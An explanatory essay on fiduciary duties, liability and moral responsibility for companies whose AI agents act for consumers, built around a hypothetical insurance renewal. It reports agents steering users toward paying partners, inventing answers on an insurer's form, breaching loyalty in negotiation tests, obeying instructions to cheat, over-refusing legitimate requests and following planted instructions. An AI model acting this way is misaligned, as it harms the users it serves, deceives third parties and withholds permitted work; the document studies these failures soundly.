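A ban on certain payments would remove the temptation. Since the end of 2012, Britain has barred financial advisers from taking commission from providers for advice on most retail investments, though insurance brokers there may still earn it. A ban is easy to understand, and nobody has to prove that a payment influenced a particular choice. But a deployer without commissions would have to charge users or find money elsewhere, and some people would lose a free service that was good enough for them. A ban on payments from sellers also wouldn't stop a company from steering users to its own products, because that involves no outside payment.

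Kolt suggests a rebuttable presumption of disloyalty, adapted from the privacy scholars Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog. The AI agent would count as disloyal unless there was an explanation of how its actions promoted the user's interests. This puts the burden on the side that has the records. Dana can't prove that the commission affected the choice, but the deployer has the standing instructions, the list of insurers and the log.

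The model's own explanation should not be enough, since models often leave out what influenced them. The deployer could produce better evidence by giving the same AI agent the same renewal request a hundred times with its partner list and a hundred times without it. If the agent chose the partner 90 times with the list and 40 times without it, the list clearly mattered. However, the test would miss a preference that came from the model's training, and a company might design its product to behave well when tested.

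Genasci Smith and colleagues want a legal duty of loyalty for developers and deployers whose AI agents act for consumers, starting with fields such as health care and finance. They think courts are unlikely to derive it from existing agency law, so they ask Congress to create it. It would include at least four obligations:

- to disclose commercial relationships that could influence the AI agent's decisions;
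- to ensure that it doesn't steer users towards the company's own products or partners in ways that materially harm their interests;
- to use the data it collects only for the user's task, unless she gives informed consent to other uses;
- to get her consent before certain high-stakes actions.

The rule on steering is weaker than section 8.02. It seems to allow a disclosed commission if the product is just as good for the user, and what counts as material is open to dispute. The data rule is stricter, and the brief compares it with a lawyer's duty not to trade shares on a client's secrets, even if the client loses nothing.

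Enforcement is the main difficulty. A user rarely notices that an AI agent has steered her, and even if she does, her loss may be only $40, too little to sue over. Genasci Smith and colleagues therefore don't want to rely on private lawsuits. Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, a discussion draft from June 2026, would require providers to register with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. It would also prohibit AI agents from benefiting their provider "to the detriment of the user".

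Companies could accept a similar duty voluntarily. Consumer Reports' *A Trust Governance Layer for AI Agents* discusses a public pledge and certificates for loyal AI agents. *Loyal Agent Evals* (Greenwood, 2026) proposes testing an agent's loyalty through its observable conduct, and a certificate would need such a test to be meaningful. But the companies with the most to gain from disloyalty are the least likely to apply for a certificate.

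These remedies work better together. Disclosure seems sufficient for small purchases where the user sees several options and makes the final choice. When an AI agent buys something important on its own, disclosure comes too late or gets too little attention, and the case for a duty backed by a presumption is much stronger. The Capitol Forum's *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman* argues that even this is probably insufficient without measures such as antitrust enforcement. If only two or three companies offer AI agents that work, a user who learns about a conflict has few alternatives.

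### Loyalty to the user and harm to others

An AI agent can also be too loyal. If Dana asks for a table at a good restaurant on Saturday, the agent could serve her best by booking ten and cancelling nine at the last minute. If thousands of agents did the same, restaurants would lose money and other diners would find every table taken. An agent that served only Dana's interests might also have deliberately hidden a burst pipe from her insurer.

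Kolt therefore proposes inclusivity as a principle for governing AI agents, meaning that designers should consider the people an agent affects as well as its users. It is hard to say whose interests count and how much. A deployer that favoured its partner insurer could claim to be balancing everyone's interests, and so use a principle meant to protect bystanders as an excuse for disloyalty. To prevent this, the principle should protect others from harm without giving them a claim to the user's business. For example, the insurer is entitled to a true answer about water damage, but not to Dana's $1,140.

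In 2025, the legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a firmer limit, that AI agents be built to obey the law even when their users tell them to break it. Human agents already work under this limit, so an AI agent would not betray Dana by refusing to lie to an insurer.

One objection is that the law is often unclear and differs between places. Gervais and Nay, whom Kolt quotes, expect that an AI agent that understands law well could handle most everyday situations, but that highly ambiguous ones would still need a court. An agent could refuse what is plainly illegal and ask about unclear cases. A more serious objection is that some governments make bad laws, and an AI agent that enforced all of them would help oppress its user. Supporters can answer by limiting the rule to serious wrongs such as fraud and hacking, and by having the agent refuse to help but not report anyone, though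 someone must then decide which laws to include.

An AI agent can also do a lot of harm without breaking the law. Booking ten tables for a user is usually legal, and so is recommending a payday loan in many American states. Requiring agents to obey the law therefore doesn't protect restaurants from an agent that serves its user too eagerly, or a borrower from an agent that doesn't serve her faithfully enough.

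### Dana's commission

Suppose the insurer paid Dana's deployer a $90 commission. If the deployer is her agent in law, it made a secret profit, and she can probably claim the $90 even if this insurer was the cheapest. It would not help the deployer to show that the model knew nothing about the commission and compared the insurers fairly, because Dana still hadn't consented to the payment.

Her acceptance of terms of service that mention commissions might count as consent, but only if the terms disclosed the material facts. She could hardly learn from "We may receive payments from partners" that only one of the two insurers compared was paying. If the deployer isn't legally her agent, she has no claim under section 8.02 and must rely on consumer law or on a new duty like the one Genasci Smith and colleagues propose.

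To recover the $10,000 flood loss, however, she would have to show that disloyalty caused it. If an insurer that paid no commission offered flood cover for $1,180, a loyal and competent agent would have bought that policy, and the damage would have been insured. Running the renewal again without the partner list could show whether the commission was the reason the agent didn't buy it. If no insurer offered flood cover for under $1,200, the deployer may owe her $90 for the secret profit, but the commission did not cause the $10,000 loss.

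## Fiduciary duties for the companies behind AI agents

Dana's claim to the commission depends on whether a court treats the deployer as her agent. Lawmakers could settle the matter by making deployers fiduciaries, whatever they call themselves. Agency is only one kind of fiduciary relationship. Trustees, company directors, lawyers, doctors and investment advisers also owe loyalty and care to the people who depend on them.

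Benthall and Shekman (2023), in *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence*, work out what fiduciary duties would require of people who build AI systems. They place the duty on the operator, the person or company that runs the system, here usually the deployer. "Fiduciary AI" is their term for a system whose design upholds a duty that its operator owes. The program owes nothing, so it doesn't have to understand loyalty. *AI Agents are not ready* argues that AI agents can't fulfil the duties of loyalty, disclosure, care and obedience. If that is right, a company that owes these duties should hesitate to hand its clients' affairs to an AI agent, but it would still owe the duties.

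### Why fiduciary duties exist

Legal scholars usually justify these duties by the vulnerability of the person who relies on the fiduciary. A patient gives a doctor power over her body, and a client gives an adviser power over her money, which the doctor or adviser could misuse. *Fiduciary Principles in AI* (Boine, 2023) cites Tamar Frankel for four features that fiduciary relationships share. The fiduciary offers a useful service that takes some expertise, and needs property or power to provide it. Handing over that property or power puts the other person at risk, and monitoring the fiduciary's work would cost her too much. Dana's renewal has all four features, since the program spent her money and made statements in her name, and a thorough check could have cost her more than it saved.

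Benthall and Shekman also report an economic justification for fiduciary duties, from Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel, that does not rely on morality. A contract that told a broker what to do in every situation would cost too much to write and enforce. The duties of loyalty and care stand in for the terms the two sides would have agreed on if bargaining had cost nothing, and a court fills in the details afterwards. The fiduciary charges more to compensate for the opportunities it gives up.

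Suppose that steering users to partner insurers earns the deployer $90 per renewal and leaves the average user $150 worse off. If the deployer gave up the commission and charged a $120 fee instead, each side would be $30 better off, so both would have agreed to a duty of loyalty. But if steering cost the average user only $40, both would do better with the commission, and the economic argument would not support banning the commission.

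The two justifications can therefore lead to different rules, especially on whether a user may waive the duty. If loyalty is only the term most people would have chosen, others should be free to waive it, but if it protects people who can't judge what they are giving up, a waiver in the terms of service defeats its purpose. Even on the economic view, a waiver means little if nobody read it, and Benthall and Shekman note that most users don't read the contracts they sign online.

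Courts sometimes find a fiduciary duty in the facts of a relationship, even when it fits no established category. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, argues that companies behind AI assistants can owe such a duty. The company must have power over the user's interests and must have undertaken to act in them. Power alone is not enough, since employers have it over employees without generally being their fiduciaries. Lange thinks a company can give this undertaking through a design that invites the user to rely on it. To decide whether a duty exists, Marks, in *AI Fiduciaries and the Law*, would look at a system's marketing, design and self-presentation, and at how people use it.

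On this approach, a program that Dana opens once a year would probably create a weaker claim than an assistant that has handled her email for months. Lange also ties duties to control, so a developer that shapes the model's objectives can owe a duty of loyalty when it does so, while a deployer that monitors the model owes a duty of care.

### Designing for the duty

Benthall and Shekman turn the duties into six steps for designing or auditing a system. They draw on subsidiary duties, which are narrower rules that spell out what loyalty and care require in one field. The examples marked "proposed" come from legal scholars and are not law.

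| Step | What the designer must answer | Example of a subsidiary duty |
|---|---|---|
| Context | What field will the system work in, and what are that field's purposes, roles and rules? | Doctors must obtain informed consent |
| Identification | Who are the principals, and do some come before others? | Platforms between several groups should rank their loyalties (proposed) |
| Assessment | What are the principals' best interests, and what is the evidence? | Trustees must follow the prudent investor rule |
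| Aggregation | Whose interests prevail when principals disagree? | Personalised services should not harm users' collective interests (proposed) |
| Loyalty | Does the system serve those interests? | Lawyers must avoid conflicts of interest |
| Care | How much prudence does the field demand? | Company directors must monitor compliance |

Fiduciary duties depend on context. A doctor owes a patient loyalty when he treats her, but not when he sells her his car. Applying this to AI agents means turning a field's customs into software requirements, and researchers have no settled method for doing so. The company that deployed Dana's agent would have to decide whether the agent is a shopping assistant or an insurance broker. A shopping assistant can reasonably concentrate on price. A designer who had a broker in mind would have made the agent check what the policy excluded, because home insurance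 is meant to protect against loss.

**Identification.** The designer can't identify the principals by technical means, and most AI systems today mainly benefit the company that deploys them. Once the designer has ranked the principals, software can follow the ranking by satisfying the first group's interests before considering the next group's. Dana is the principal here, and the insurer isn't, even though it pays the deployer. With Dana's informed consent, the program might use the commission, but only to choose between two policies that were equally good for her.

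**Assessment.** A program can try to infer what people want from what they do, a method called inverse reinforcement learning. It assumes that each choice maximises a value:

V(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) + β × E[V(s′)] }

Here s is the present situation, a is the action, r is its immediate reward, and E[V(s′)] is the expected value of the next situation. The number β, between 0 and 1, measures how much the person cares about the future. But many different combinations of rewards and β can explain the same behaviour.

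Suppose Dana once turned down flood cover that cost $40 more. In a simple version of the model, she buys the cover if β × p × $10,000 is more than $40, where p is her estimate of the chance of a $10,000 flood and β is the weight she gives to future losses. Her refusal fits p = 1 percent and β = 0.3, which make the cover worth $30 to her. In that case, she knows the risk but cares little about next year. Her refusal fits p = 0.3 percent and β = 0.95 almost equally well ($28.50), in which case she cares about the future but underestimates the flood risk. She may also have missed the offer altogether. Telling her the true risk would help if she underestimates it, but not if she already knows it and cares little about next year.

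Asking people doesn't fully solve this, because their answers change with the wording of the question. Sometimes the law supplies a standard instead. The prudent investor rule requires trustees to balance risk and return as modern portfolio theory recommends, so they don't have to work out each beneficiary's preferences. A similar rule for prudent homeowners might require insurance against the ordinary risks at an address unless the owner knowingly declines it. Dana's program would then have had to tell her about the flood exclusion.

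**Aggregation.** Suppose Dana and her brother own the house together. She wants flood cover, and he wants the cheapest policy. The first policy costs $1,140 without flood cover, the second $1,180 with it, and the third $1,190 without it. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that any way of picking one winner from people's rankings lets one person decide, allows only two outcomes, or can reward people for misstating their preferences. Benthall and Shekman suggest relaxing the requirement for a complete ranking. The program could then drop the third policy, which is worse for both owners than the first, and leave them to discuss the other two.

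A deployer with many users faces the same problem on a larger scale. Trustees and directors have a duty of impartiality, which lets them treat beneficiaries unequally as long as self-interest and favouritism don't influence their decisions. If 300 users live by rivers and an insurer offers only 100 cheap flood policies, the deployer could give them to the users at greatest risk, but not to those who pay it the highest fees.

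**Loyalty.** Benthall and Shekman set out both a general rule against designs that conflict with the principal's interests and specific rules, such as collecting no more data than the task requires. The main technical problem, as with Dana's instruction, is that the program's objective may leave out something she cares about. The deployer would have to include flood cover in that objective and exclude its own commission. According to Lange, a fiduciary with a conflict of interest must eliminate it, neutralise it or stop acting.

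**Care.** A program that puts its user's interests first can still do poor work. The duty of care requires a fiduciary to become informed before making decisions and to prevent foreseeable harm. The standard depends on the field. A professional trustee, for example, must know more about investing than an ordinary reasonable person.

Benthall and Shekman illustrate care with inductive bias, the assumptions that a learning system falls back on when its data are thin. The mathematics is Bayes' rule:

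odds after the evidence = likelihood ratio × odds before the evidence

Suppose one house in ten has had water damage, so the odds that Dana's has are 1 to 9. If Dana's files don't mention water damage, and this omission would be about equally likely whether or not the house had been damaged, the likelihood ratio is about 1 and the odds stay at 1 to 9. "No water damage" is then the most likely answer, but it is based on how common damage is in other houses. A careful deployer would design the program to detect this and ask Dana.

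The six steps would probably have led to a different policy, or at least to two questions before the purchase, but they would not guarantee her compensation. Benthall and Shekman call their procedure necessary at best and never sufficient, because judges apply the broad duties after the event. A deployer might also ask for the leniency judges show company directors, who don't breach their duty of care merely because an informed decision made in good faith turns out badly. That argument would be weak if the deployer had looked at only two insurers to save money.

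### Testing AI models on fiduciary standards

*Large Language Models as Fiduciaries* (Nay, 2023) proposes that a user could simply add "serve as a fiduciary to me" to her instruction, provided the model had learned from legal texts what that means. To test this, Nay narrowed more than 18,000 US court opinions that mentioned a breach of fiduciary duty to just over 500. An OpenAI model broke each opinion into situations, actions and the court's view of each action. That model and others then predicted from the situation and the action whether the court's view was positive or negative.

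The best model, GPT-3.5, was right 78 percent of the time, its predecessor 73 percent and a small model from 2020 only 27 percent. Always giving the same answer would have scored about 50 percent. The small model could do worse because it could also answer "unsure", which was never correct. The labels may be unreliable, since GPT-3.5 produced them and some of the extracted situations describe what plaintiffs alleged. Nay called the work a first step, and it is now mostly of historical interest. It also tested only whether models recognise a breach, not whether they avoid one.

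*Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) tested how AI agents behaved when negotiating refunds, bills and sales for a simulated principal, who set limits and could approve or refuse requests. An agent succeeded only if it achieved the right outcome without breaching loyalty, authority or confidentiality. Across 1,764 scenarios, the 17 openly available models had success rates of between 6 and 75 percent. They breached at least one duty in 48 percent of the agreements they reached, so a completed deal was poor evidence that the agent had served its principal faithfully.

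Liu measured the price of an indiscretion with

surplus = (v − r) / (v* − r)

where v is the agreed value, r the principal's limit and v* the best that a faithful agent could have achieved. If a seller's limit is $400 and the best possible price is $500, a sale at $470 scores 0.7. A simple rule-based agent averaged 0.70. When Liu added one sentence revealing the principal's limit, its average dropped to zero, because the other side then offered exactly that limit. This opponent was deliberately harsher than most current AI negotiators. Liu also ran the models with little or no reasoning, so better products may do better, but on the one model Liu used to try remedies, neither prompts nor an added software check helped much.

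Training seems more promising. In *Loyal Agents* (2026), small models leaked exploitable information less often after training against an AI opponent, by 31 to 44 percentage points in single exchanges. But an agent can also become too cautious. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) therefore also tests whether an agent refuses its own principal's legitimate requests. In Greenwood's small evaluation of 47 scenarios, a question about the "fiduciary spirit" exposed this excessive caution. This suggests that including the word "fiduciary" in an instruction may not be enough.

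### The dispute over information fiduciaries

The idea of making technology companies fiduciaries is older than today's AI agents. In the mid-2010s the law professor Jack Balkin proposed treating companies such as Facebook and Google as "information fiduciaries". These companies know a great deal about their users, who know little about them and have to trust them with personal data. Balkin wanted the companies to owe users duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty, though lighter ones than a doctor owes patients.

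Lina Khan and David Pozen objected in 2019 that such companies already have duties to shareholders. If a company profits by holding users' attention and selling it to advertisers, a duty to users would conflict with its managers' duty to shareholders. Khan and Pozen also feared that the proposal would distract lawmakers from stronger measures, such as antitrust action.

Balkin replied in 2020 that managers must pursue profit within the law. If a statute required loyalty to users, managers could not use their shareholders' interests to justify breaking it, just as they cannot use those interests to justify dumping toxic waste. Benthall and Shekman, drawing on the legal scholar Andrew Tuch, add that fines and a damaged reputation would also hurt shareholders.

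The reply seems right as a matter of law, since banks with shareholders own investment advisers that owe duties to their clients. The financial argument is weaker, because it depends on the company getting caught. A deployer that earns $90 from each of 100,000 renewals takes in $9 million. If a regulator catches one such scheme in five, the fine has to exceed $45 million to make honesty more profitable. Khan and Pozen's practical worry therefore remains, especially for AI agents, whose users rarely see that they are being steered. Balkin's comparison with a doctor, however, fits a company that offers to buy insurance for someone better than it fits a social network.

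When the other side of a deal is a business such as Dana's insurer, a company behind an AI agent can put its user first and owe the insurer only honesty, but that ranking doesn't help when both sides are its users. For example, one company's AI agents might bargain for both the buyer and the seller of a bicycle, where each extra dollar for the seller comes from the buyer. The company could keep each user's secrets from the other and give both the same model. Selling one of them a stronger model would be hard to reconcile with impartiality, since stronger models got better prices in Anthropic's market experiment. Lange leaves conflicts between users for later work.

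A company can also use "best interests" as an excuse to overrule people. Benthall and Shekman prefer this standard to plain obedience because instructions are incomplete. Their example is an email provider that keeps deleted messages for a while in case the user made a mistake. They also cite a scholar who thinks a data fiduciary may have to be more patient than its principal. In Dana's case, raising β from 0.3 to 0.95 makes flood cover worth $95, so a patient program would buy it even though she had turned it down.

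Trust law accepts some of this. A trustee who follows the prudent investor rule does not have to sell shares because a beneficiary objects to a company's politics. The same approach is harder to defend when an adult is spending her own money. If Dana knows the risk and prefers to keep the $40, the program should respect that. Her best interests are a more useful guide when the program fills gaps in her instruction or decides what to warn her about.

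### Who owes these duties now

Investment advisers owe their clients fiduciary duties even when software makes the decisions. ZwillGen's *The Fiduciary in the Machine* (2026), a law firm's essay, argues that human supervision then gives clients little protection, because an adviser who nominally oversees 10,000 automated accounts can't exercise judgment over any of them. The firm also points out that the software's developer normally owes the client no such duty. ERISA, the US law on employee benefit plans, offers a possible model. It makes a service provider a fiduciary to the extent that the provider has discretion over a plan's assets or gives investment advice for a fee, even without a contract with each employee.

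The European Union's Data Governance Act of 2022 imposed a fiduciary duty on data intermediaries, companies that help people share their data with organisations that want to use it. Benthall and Shekman explain that these companies may use the data only to provide that service and may not make the price of the service depend on whether a customer buys other services. A program that buys insurance probably falls outside this category, because its main business is not data sharing.

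American bills would go further. In March 2026 Senator Marsha Blackburn released a draft of nearly 300 pages that would place a duty of care on AI developers, according to Roll Call (2026). That duty could cover an AI agent that invents answers on insurance forms, but it would do less about one that competently steers users towards a partner company.

Senator Warner's draft AI AGENT Act includes a duty of loyalty. The bill's duties could not be waived, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), so a deployer couldn't remove them in its terms of service. *AI AGENT Act* (2026), a summary of the draft by Warner's office, adds that companies could not use a user's data commercially beyond what is strictly necessary. Large platforms would also have to give users' AI agents access, which would change disputes like Amazon's with Perplexity.

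Biometric Update reports that independent bodies could certify providers, and that certification would create a rebuttable presumption of compliance. Kolt suggests the opposite, a presumption of disloyalty. A user who suspected a certified provider of steering would have to rebut the presumption of compliance without access to the company's records, unless the regulator obtained them for her.

The draft might not have helped Dana. As quoted in Tech Policy Press, it covers agents that a user authorises to deal with a "large online platform", meaning one with at least 50 million US customers or subscribers. It would apparently create no duty to her if a program renewed her policy on a smaller insurer's website.

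## Moral responsibility when the user did not know

A law like Senator Warner's draft could settle what a deployer owes its users, but not whether anyone did wrong. Dana's insurer received a false statement in her name, and it may reasonably want to know whether she, someone else or nobody is to blame.

### Blame, answerability and repair

Responsibility can mean blame, answerability or a duty to repair. To blame someone is to criticise or resent her for doing wrong. A person is answerable if she owes others an explanation of what she did and why. A duty to repair is a duty to put things right, for instance by correcting a mistake or paying for damage. If a man borrows a book and a burst pipe in his flat ruins it, he isn't to blame, but he should explain what happened and probably replace the book. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, describes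 a European Commission report on driverless cars that similarly distinguishes between having nobody to blame after a crash, nobody to account for the harm in public, and nobody to pay.

Legal liability is separate from all of these. People can be held strictly liable even if they took every precaution, and someone who breaks a promise to a friend can deserve blame even though no court would hear the case.

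Blame usually requires control and knowledge. In *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, Kneer and Christen (2024) give the example of a driver whose wheel comes off. She is not to blame for the damage if she drove responsibly, had the car checked regularly and couldn't have foreseen the problem.

Dana did not know what the AI agent wrote on the form, and she did not control its wording. Blame matters more for the false statement than for the missed flood exclusion. The exclusion mainly harmed Dana herself, so missing it was at most imprudent, but the false statement put the insurer's money at risk.

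### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from how people ordinarily assign responsibility for machines. If someone uses a candle normally and burns down his house, he is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. An operating manual (or, for a candle, common knowledge) gives the user control by telling him what the product will do.

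Machines that learn disrupt this arrangement. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings after it began operating.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. He considers blaming the programmers, the commanding officer and the machine, and finds a problem with each. Together, the two papers support this argument:

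1. A person is to blame for a harm only if she had enough control over what caused it and enough knowledge to foresee it.
2. The machine is not to blame, because it is not a moral agent.
3. The people who made the machine could neither foresee nor control the harmful act.
4. The person who used it couldn't either.
5. So nobody is to blame.

Sparrow holds that a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it, and concludes that armies should not use autonomous weapons. Matthias thinks society can't do without learning machines, so morality and law will have to deal with the responsibility gap they create.

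*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) applies the argument to AI agents. A user can't predict what an agent will do, even though she wrote the instruction, because it may make things up or follow instructions planted by a third party. Matthias's machines are unpredictable because they keep learning while in use, but the language model behind Dana's agent was probably the same after her renewal as before it. The model is hard to predict because it is complex and opaque, which some authors Kneer and Christen survey consider enough to create a gap.

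### Which premises hold

The premise about the machine is the easiest to defend. Sparrow argues that we can hold a machine responsible only if we can punish it, and that we can punish only something that can suffer. People do hold companies responsible even though companies can't suffer, and Danaher mentions a proposal by Christian List to treat some AI systems as similar to group agents. But a company has staff who can understand a complaint and money it doesn't want to lose, and Dana's AI agent has neither.

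The premises about makers and users are weaker, because they don't distinguish a particular act from a kind of act. The deployer could easily have foreseen that an agent would sometimes make up an answer to fill an empty field, a well-known fault of language models, even if it couldn't have foreseen the exact words on Dana's form. Similarly, someone who lets an untrained dog loose in a park is to blame if it bites, even without knowing whom it will bite. Matthias partly concedes this in a footnote, saying that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling it without proper warnings. He calls this a different point, but it is the main one in Dana's case, because people at the company controlled how they tested the agent and what they told its users.

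People can also be responsible for the act of delegating. Danaher reports Sven Nyholm's view that people can be responsible for machines they supervise and direct, as they are for human subordinates. Sparrow doubts that this is fair once the machine really makes its own choices. He compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who are not fully responsible for what they do and not fully under their commanders' control. But the comparison seems to weaken his argument. A commander who sends children into battle is surely to blame for the killings that follow, because he should never have given them weapons.

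This reply puts less responsibility on Dana than on the deployer. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the user "the final responsibility" for choosing to use the service, and treats the provider's responsibility as unavoidable only for serious bugs. But in Matthias's candle example, responsibility passes to the user because she knows what the product will do. Terms of service that say an AI agent may make mistakes don't tell Dana which mistakes to expect, so they give her hardly any more control. She can be held responsible for choosing this agent and for her instruction, but not for everything it wrote.

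Vallor and Vierkant, in *Find the Gap*, object to the first premise. People regularly hold one another responsible despite gaps in knowledge and control, and this practice would make no sense if such gaps cancelled responsibility. They justify the practice on the grounds that it helps people become more responsible. By this reasoning, blaming deployers would be right if it made them test their agents more carefully. But the same reasoning could justify blaming a careful company as a warning to others, so it needs a limit based on fairness.

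### Denying the gap or welcoming it

Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that the gap exists. According to Danaher's summary of the argument, either responsibility leads back to a person, who can then answer for the harm, or there is no suitable target for blame and it is a mistake to demand one.

The second possibility is realistic for some harms. If a storm brings down a tree, it is not a moral problem that nobody is responsible. But an AI agent is a product that a company built and sold, so it is reasonable to ask why the company released it. Tigard suggests acting against designers afterwards or improving the technology, but *Mele's Digital Zygote* objects that debugging a faulty network does not stop developers from releasing other unsafe ones.

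Danaher accepts that responsibility gaps exist and argues that some are welcome. In his example, a doctor can save only one of two patients, aged 80 and 50. Whichever she chooses, she fails someone she had a duty to help. Letting a machine choose could spare her some of this burden, but only if people did not then insist on holding someone responsible. Danaher claims only that this is sometimes a good reason to accept a gap. That reason doesn't apply in Dana's case, because a true answer about the house would have wronged nobody. Even in the hospital, someone has to decide how the machine ranks patients, so part of the burden may move to that person.

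### Answering without being at fault

In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener argues that AI creates too many responsible people, not too few, where "responsible" means answerable rather than blameworthy. His main example is a lorry driver who is driving carefully but, through bad luck, kills a child. It would be callous of the driver to say that the death had nothing to do with him. He owes the parents an explanation, even if it is only that he did his best and couldn't stop in time.

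On Kiener's account, a person is answerable for a harm if she caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against that kind of harm. This differs from strict liability because someone who took enough care can still escape blame and legal penalties. Each person's responsibility does not shrink as more people share it.

So the insurer could ask Dana, the deployer and the developer about the false statement, and each would owe it an answer. Dana could say that she had given the agent only a price and never saw the form. The deployer would have to explain why its agent could answer questions about a house it had no information about. Kiener admits that so much responsibility is hard to handle in practice. For example, if ten companies each owed the insurer an explanation, each might blame the others.

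One remedy is for someone to accept responsibility in advance. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that a person of high enough standing could give a "blank check" for whatever a military robot does. A deployer could make a similar promise about its AI agent. The promise would create duties to explain what the agent did and repair any harm, but it is doubtful whether a promise can create blame. For example, a father who pays his son's speeding fine is not to blame for the speeding.

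Answerability also depends on someone asking for reasons. *Technological Answerability and the Severance Problem*, also by Tigard, discusses such demands as a way to locate responsibility. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) found clearly visible effects on third parties in 30 of the artifacts it studied, but those affected rarely received notice or a way to challenge what the agent had done. If Dana's insurer doesn't know that a program filled in the form, it will ask her about it, even though she knows the least.

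### When ignorance excuses

Ignorance often excuses people from blame. Someone who unknowingly serves a guest poisoned sugar from an ordinary sugar bowl is not to blame. But a doctor who prescribes a drug without checking for allergies can't defend herself by saying she didn't know about the patient's allergy, because her ignorance was her own fault.

In "Culpability and Ignorance" (2003), the philosopher Gideon Rosen argues that a person is to blame for her ignorance only if it came from an earlier blameworthy act, such as skipping a check. If she didn't realise she ought to check, she is to blame for that ignorance only if it also came from an earlier fault, and so on. The chain can end only where she did something she knew was wrong. Since it is hard to tell whether she ever did, Rosen concludes that people can rarely be confident in blaming anyone.

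George Sher's book *Who Knew?* (2009) defends a wider view of blame. In one of his examples, a mother leaves the family dog in a hot van while she collects her children from school. She is caught up in a dispute there for hours and forgets the dog, which collapses from the heat. She didn't choose to forget it, but Sher thinks she can still be to blame, because she should have remembered and her own attitudes and habits of mind led her to forget.

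Rosen's view seems too lenient, since the most thoughtless people would escape blame by never noticing the duties they neglect. On Sher's view, people might be blamed for being tired or distracted. How much the disagreement matters depends on what Dana could have known.

Suppose first that she couldn't have seen the answer. The AI agent answered the question about water damage on a web page that it never showed her, and the insurer sent no copy. Both philosophers would excuse her, unless she already had reason to think that this agent made up answers. But once she learns that the answer was wrong, she must correct it, because a duty to repair doesn't depend on blame, and she is to blame if she then says nothing.

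Now suppose the agent showed Dana the answer on a short, clear screen, and she tapped "submit" without reading it. Sher could blame her, while Rosen would first ask whether she believed she ought to read it. Sher's answer seems better here. Skipping a check can be rational when a user risks only her own money, but Dana was also risking the insurer's, and reading the screen would have taken a few seconds. Her fault is small, though, and even smaller if this was her fiftieth approval request that day.

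In a third version, Dana prefers not to know. She remembers a burst pipe and suspects the truth would raise her premium. When the agent offers to show her the form, she declines so that she won't have to see what it wrote. Even Rosen could blame her if she knows that avoiding the form is wrong. She seems nearly as bad as someone who types the lie herself, although she only suspects a false answer and didn't ask the agent for one.

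The deployer's ignorance is harder to excuse than most users', because the deployer can find out with fairly little effort how often its agent invents answers. A company that avoids measuring this because it would then have to fix the problem is behaving like the third Dana.

### Cheating through a machine

Experiments suggest that many people will let a machine cheat for them if they don't have to tell it how. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, asked 597 people to report ten private die rolls. Participants earned one cent per point, so they could make more money by reporting higher numbers than they rolled. Some reported the rolls themselves, and others delegated the reports to a machine in one of three ways.

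| How participants reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| They reported the rolls themselves | About 95% |
| They told the machine what to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| They chose example data to train the machine | About 50% |
| They set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

The results were very similar in a second experiment, where 801 people could choose whether to delegate. A dial lets someone leave the lie to the machine instead of spelling it out in exact rules. The most anyone could earn was 60 cents and cheating had no obvious victim, so people might be more honest on an insurance form.

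People did not clearly ask machines to cheat more than they asked human agents to. When participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, Köbis and colleagues found no meaningful difference between instructions to machines and to humans in the die game. In another game, participants decided how much income to declare for a tax that went to the Red Cross. On average, they wanted a machine to declare 82.9 percent of the income and a human agent to declare 85.0 percent.

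The larger difference was in obedience. Human agents obeyed only about 25 to 40 percent of instructions to cheat fully, even though refusing cost them money. The four language models obeyed about 60 percent in the tax game and 95 percent in the die game. These models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are old now. Cheating fell the most when the user's instruction included an explicit ban on that specific kind of cheating.

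Köbis and colleagues advise against interfaces that make it easier for users to claim they didn't know how a machine would interpret their instructions. Dana's "renew for under $1,200" also sets a goal and leaves the method open. That doesn't make her a cheat, because she could expect the agent to find a cheap policy honestly, whereas in the die game only false reports could increase the payment. Her instruction would look worse if she knew that every honest quote was above $1,200.

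Delegating a decision can also change whom others blame for it. In Bartling and Fischbacher's *Shifting the Blame* (2012), people could choose between a fair and an unfair division of money, or leave the choice to someone else. When the result was unfair, those who lost out mainly punished the person who made the final choice, not the one who delegated it.

That experiment involved only humans, and the evidence on machines is mixed. Kneer and Christen cite some studies in which people judged AI less harshly than humans, and others in which people blamed it as much or more. If people do blame the AI, the humans behind it may escape blame they deserve.

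### Many hands and moral crumple zones

It can also be hard to assign blame when many people contribute to a harm. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied this "problem of many hands" to software in "Accountability in a Computerized Society" (1996). One of her cases is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Programming errors, poor safety engineering and other failures contributed, so no one person's fault explained the injuries.

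AI agents increase the number of people and organisations involved in an act, including companies the user has never heard of. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), by Leibo and colleagues, warns that responsibility for AI agents may become too diffuse to have any force. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) asks whether responsibility should lie with the agent's owner, the user who triggered the act or the organisation that deployed the agent, and leaves the question open.

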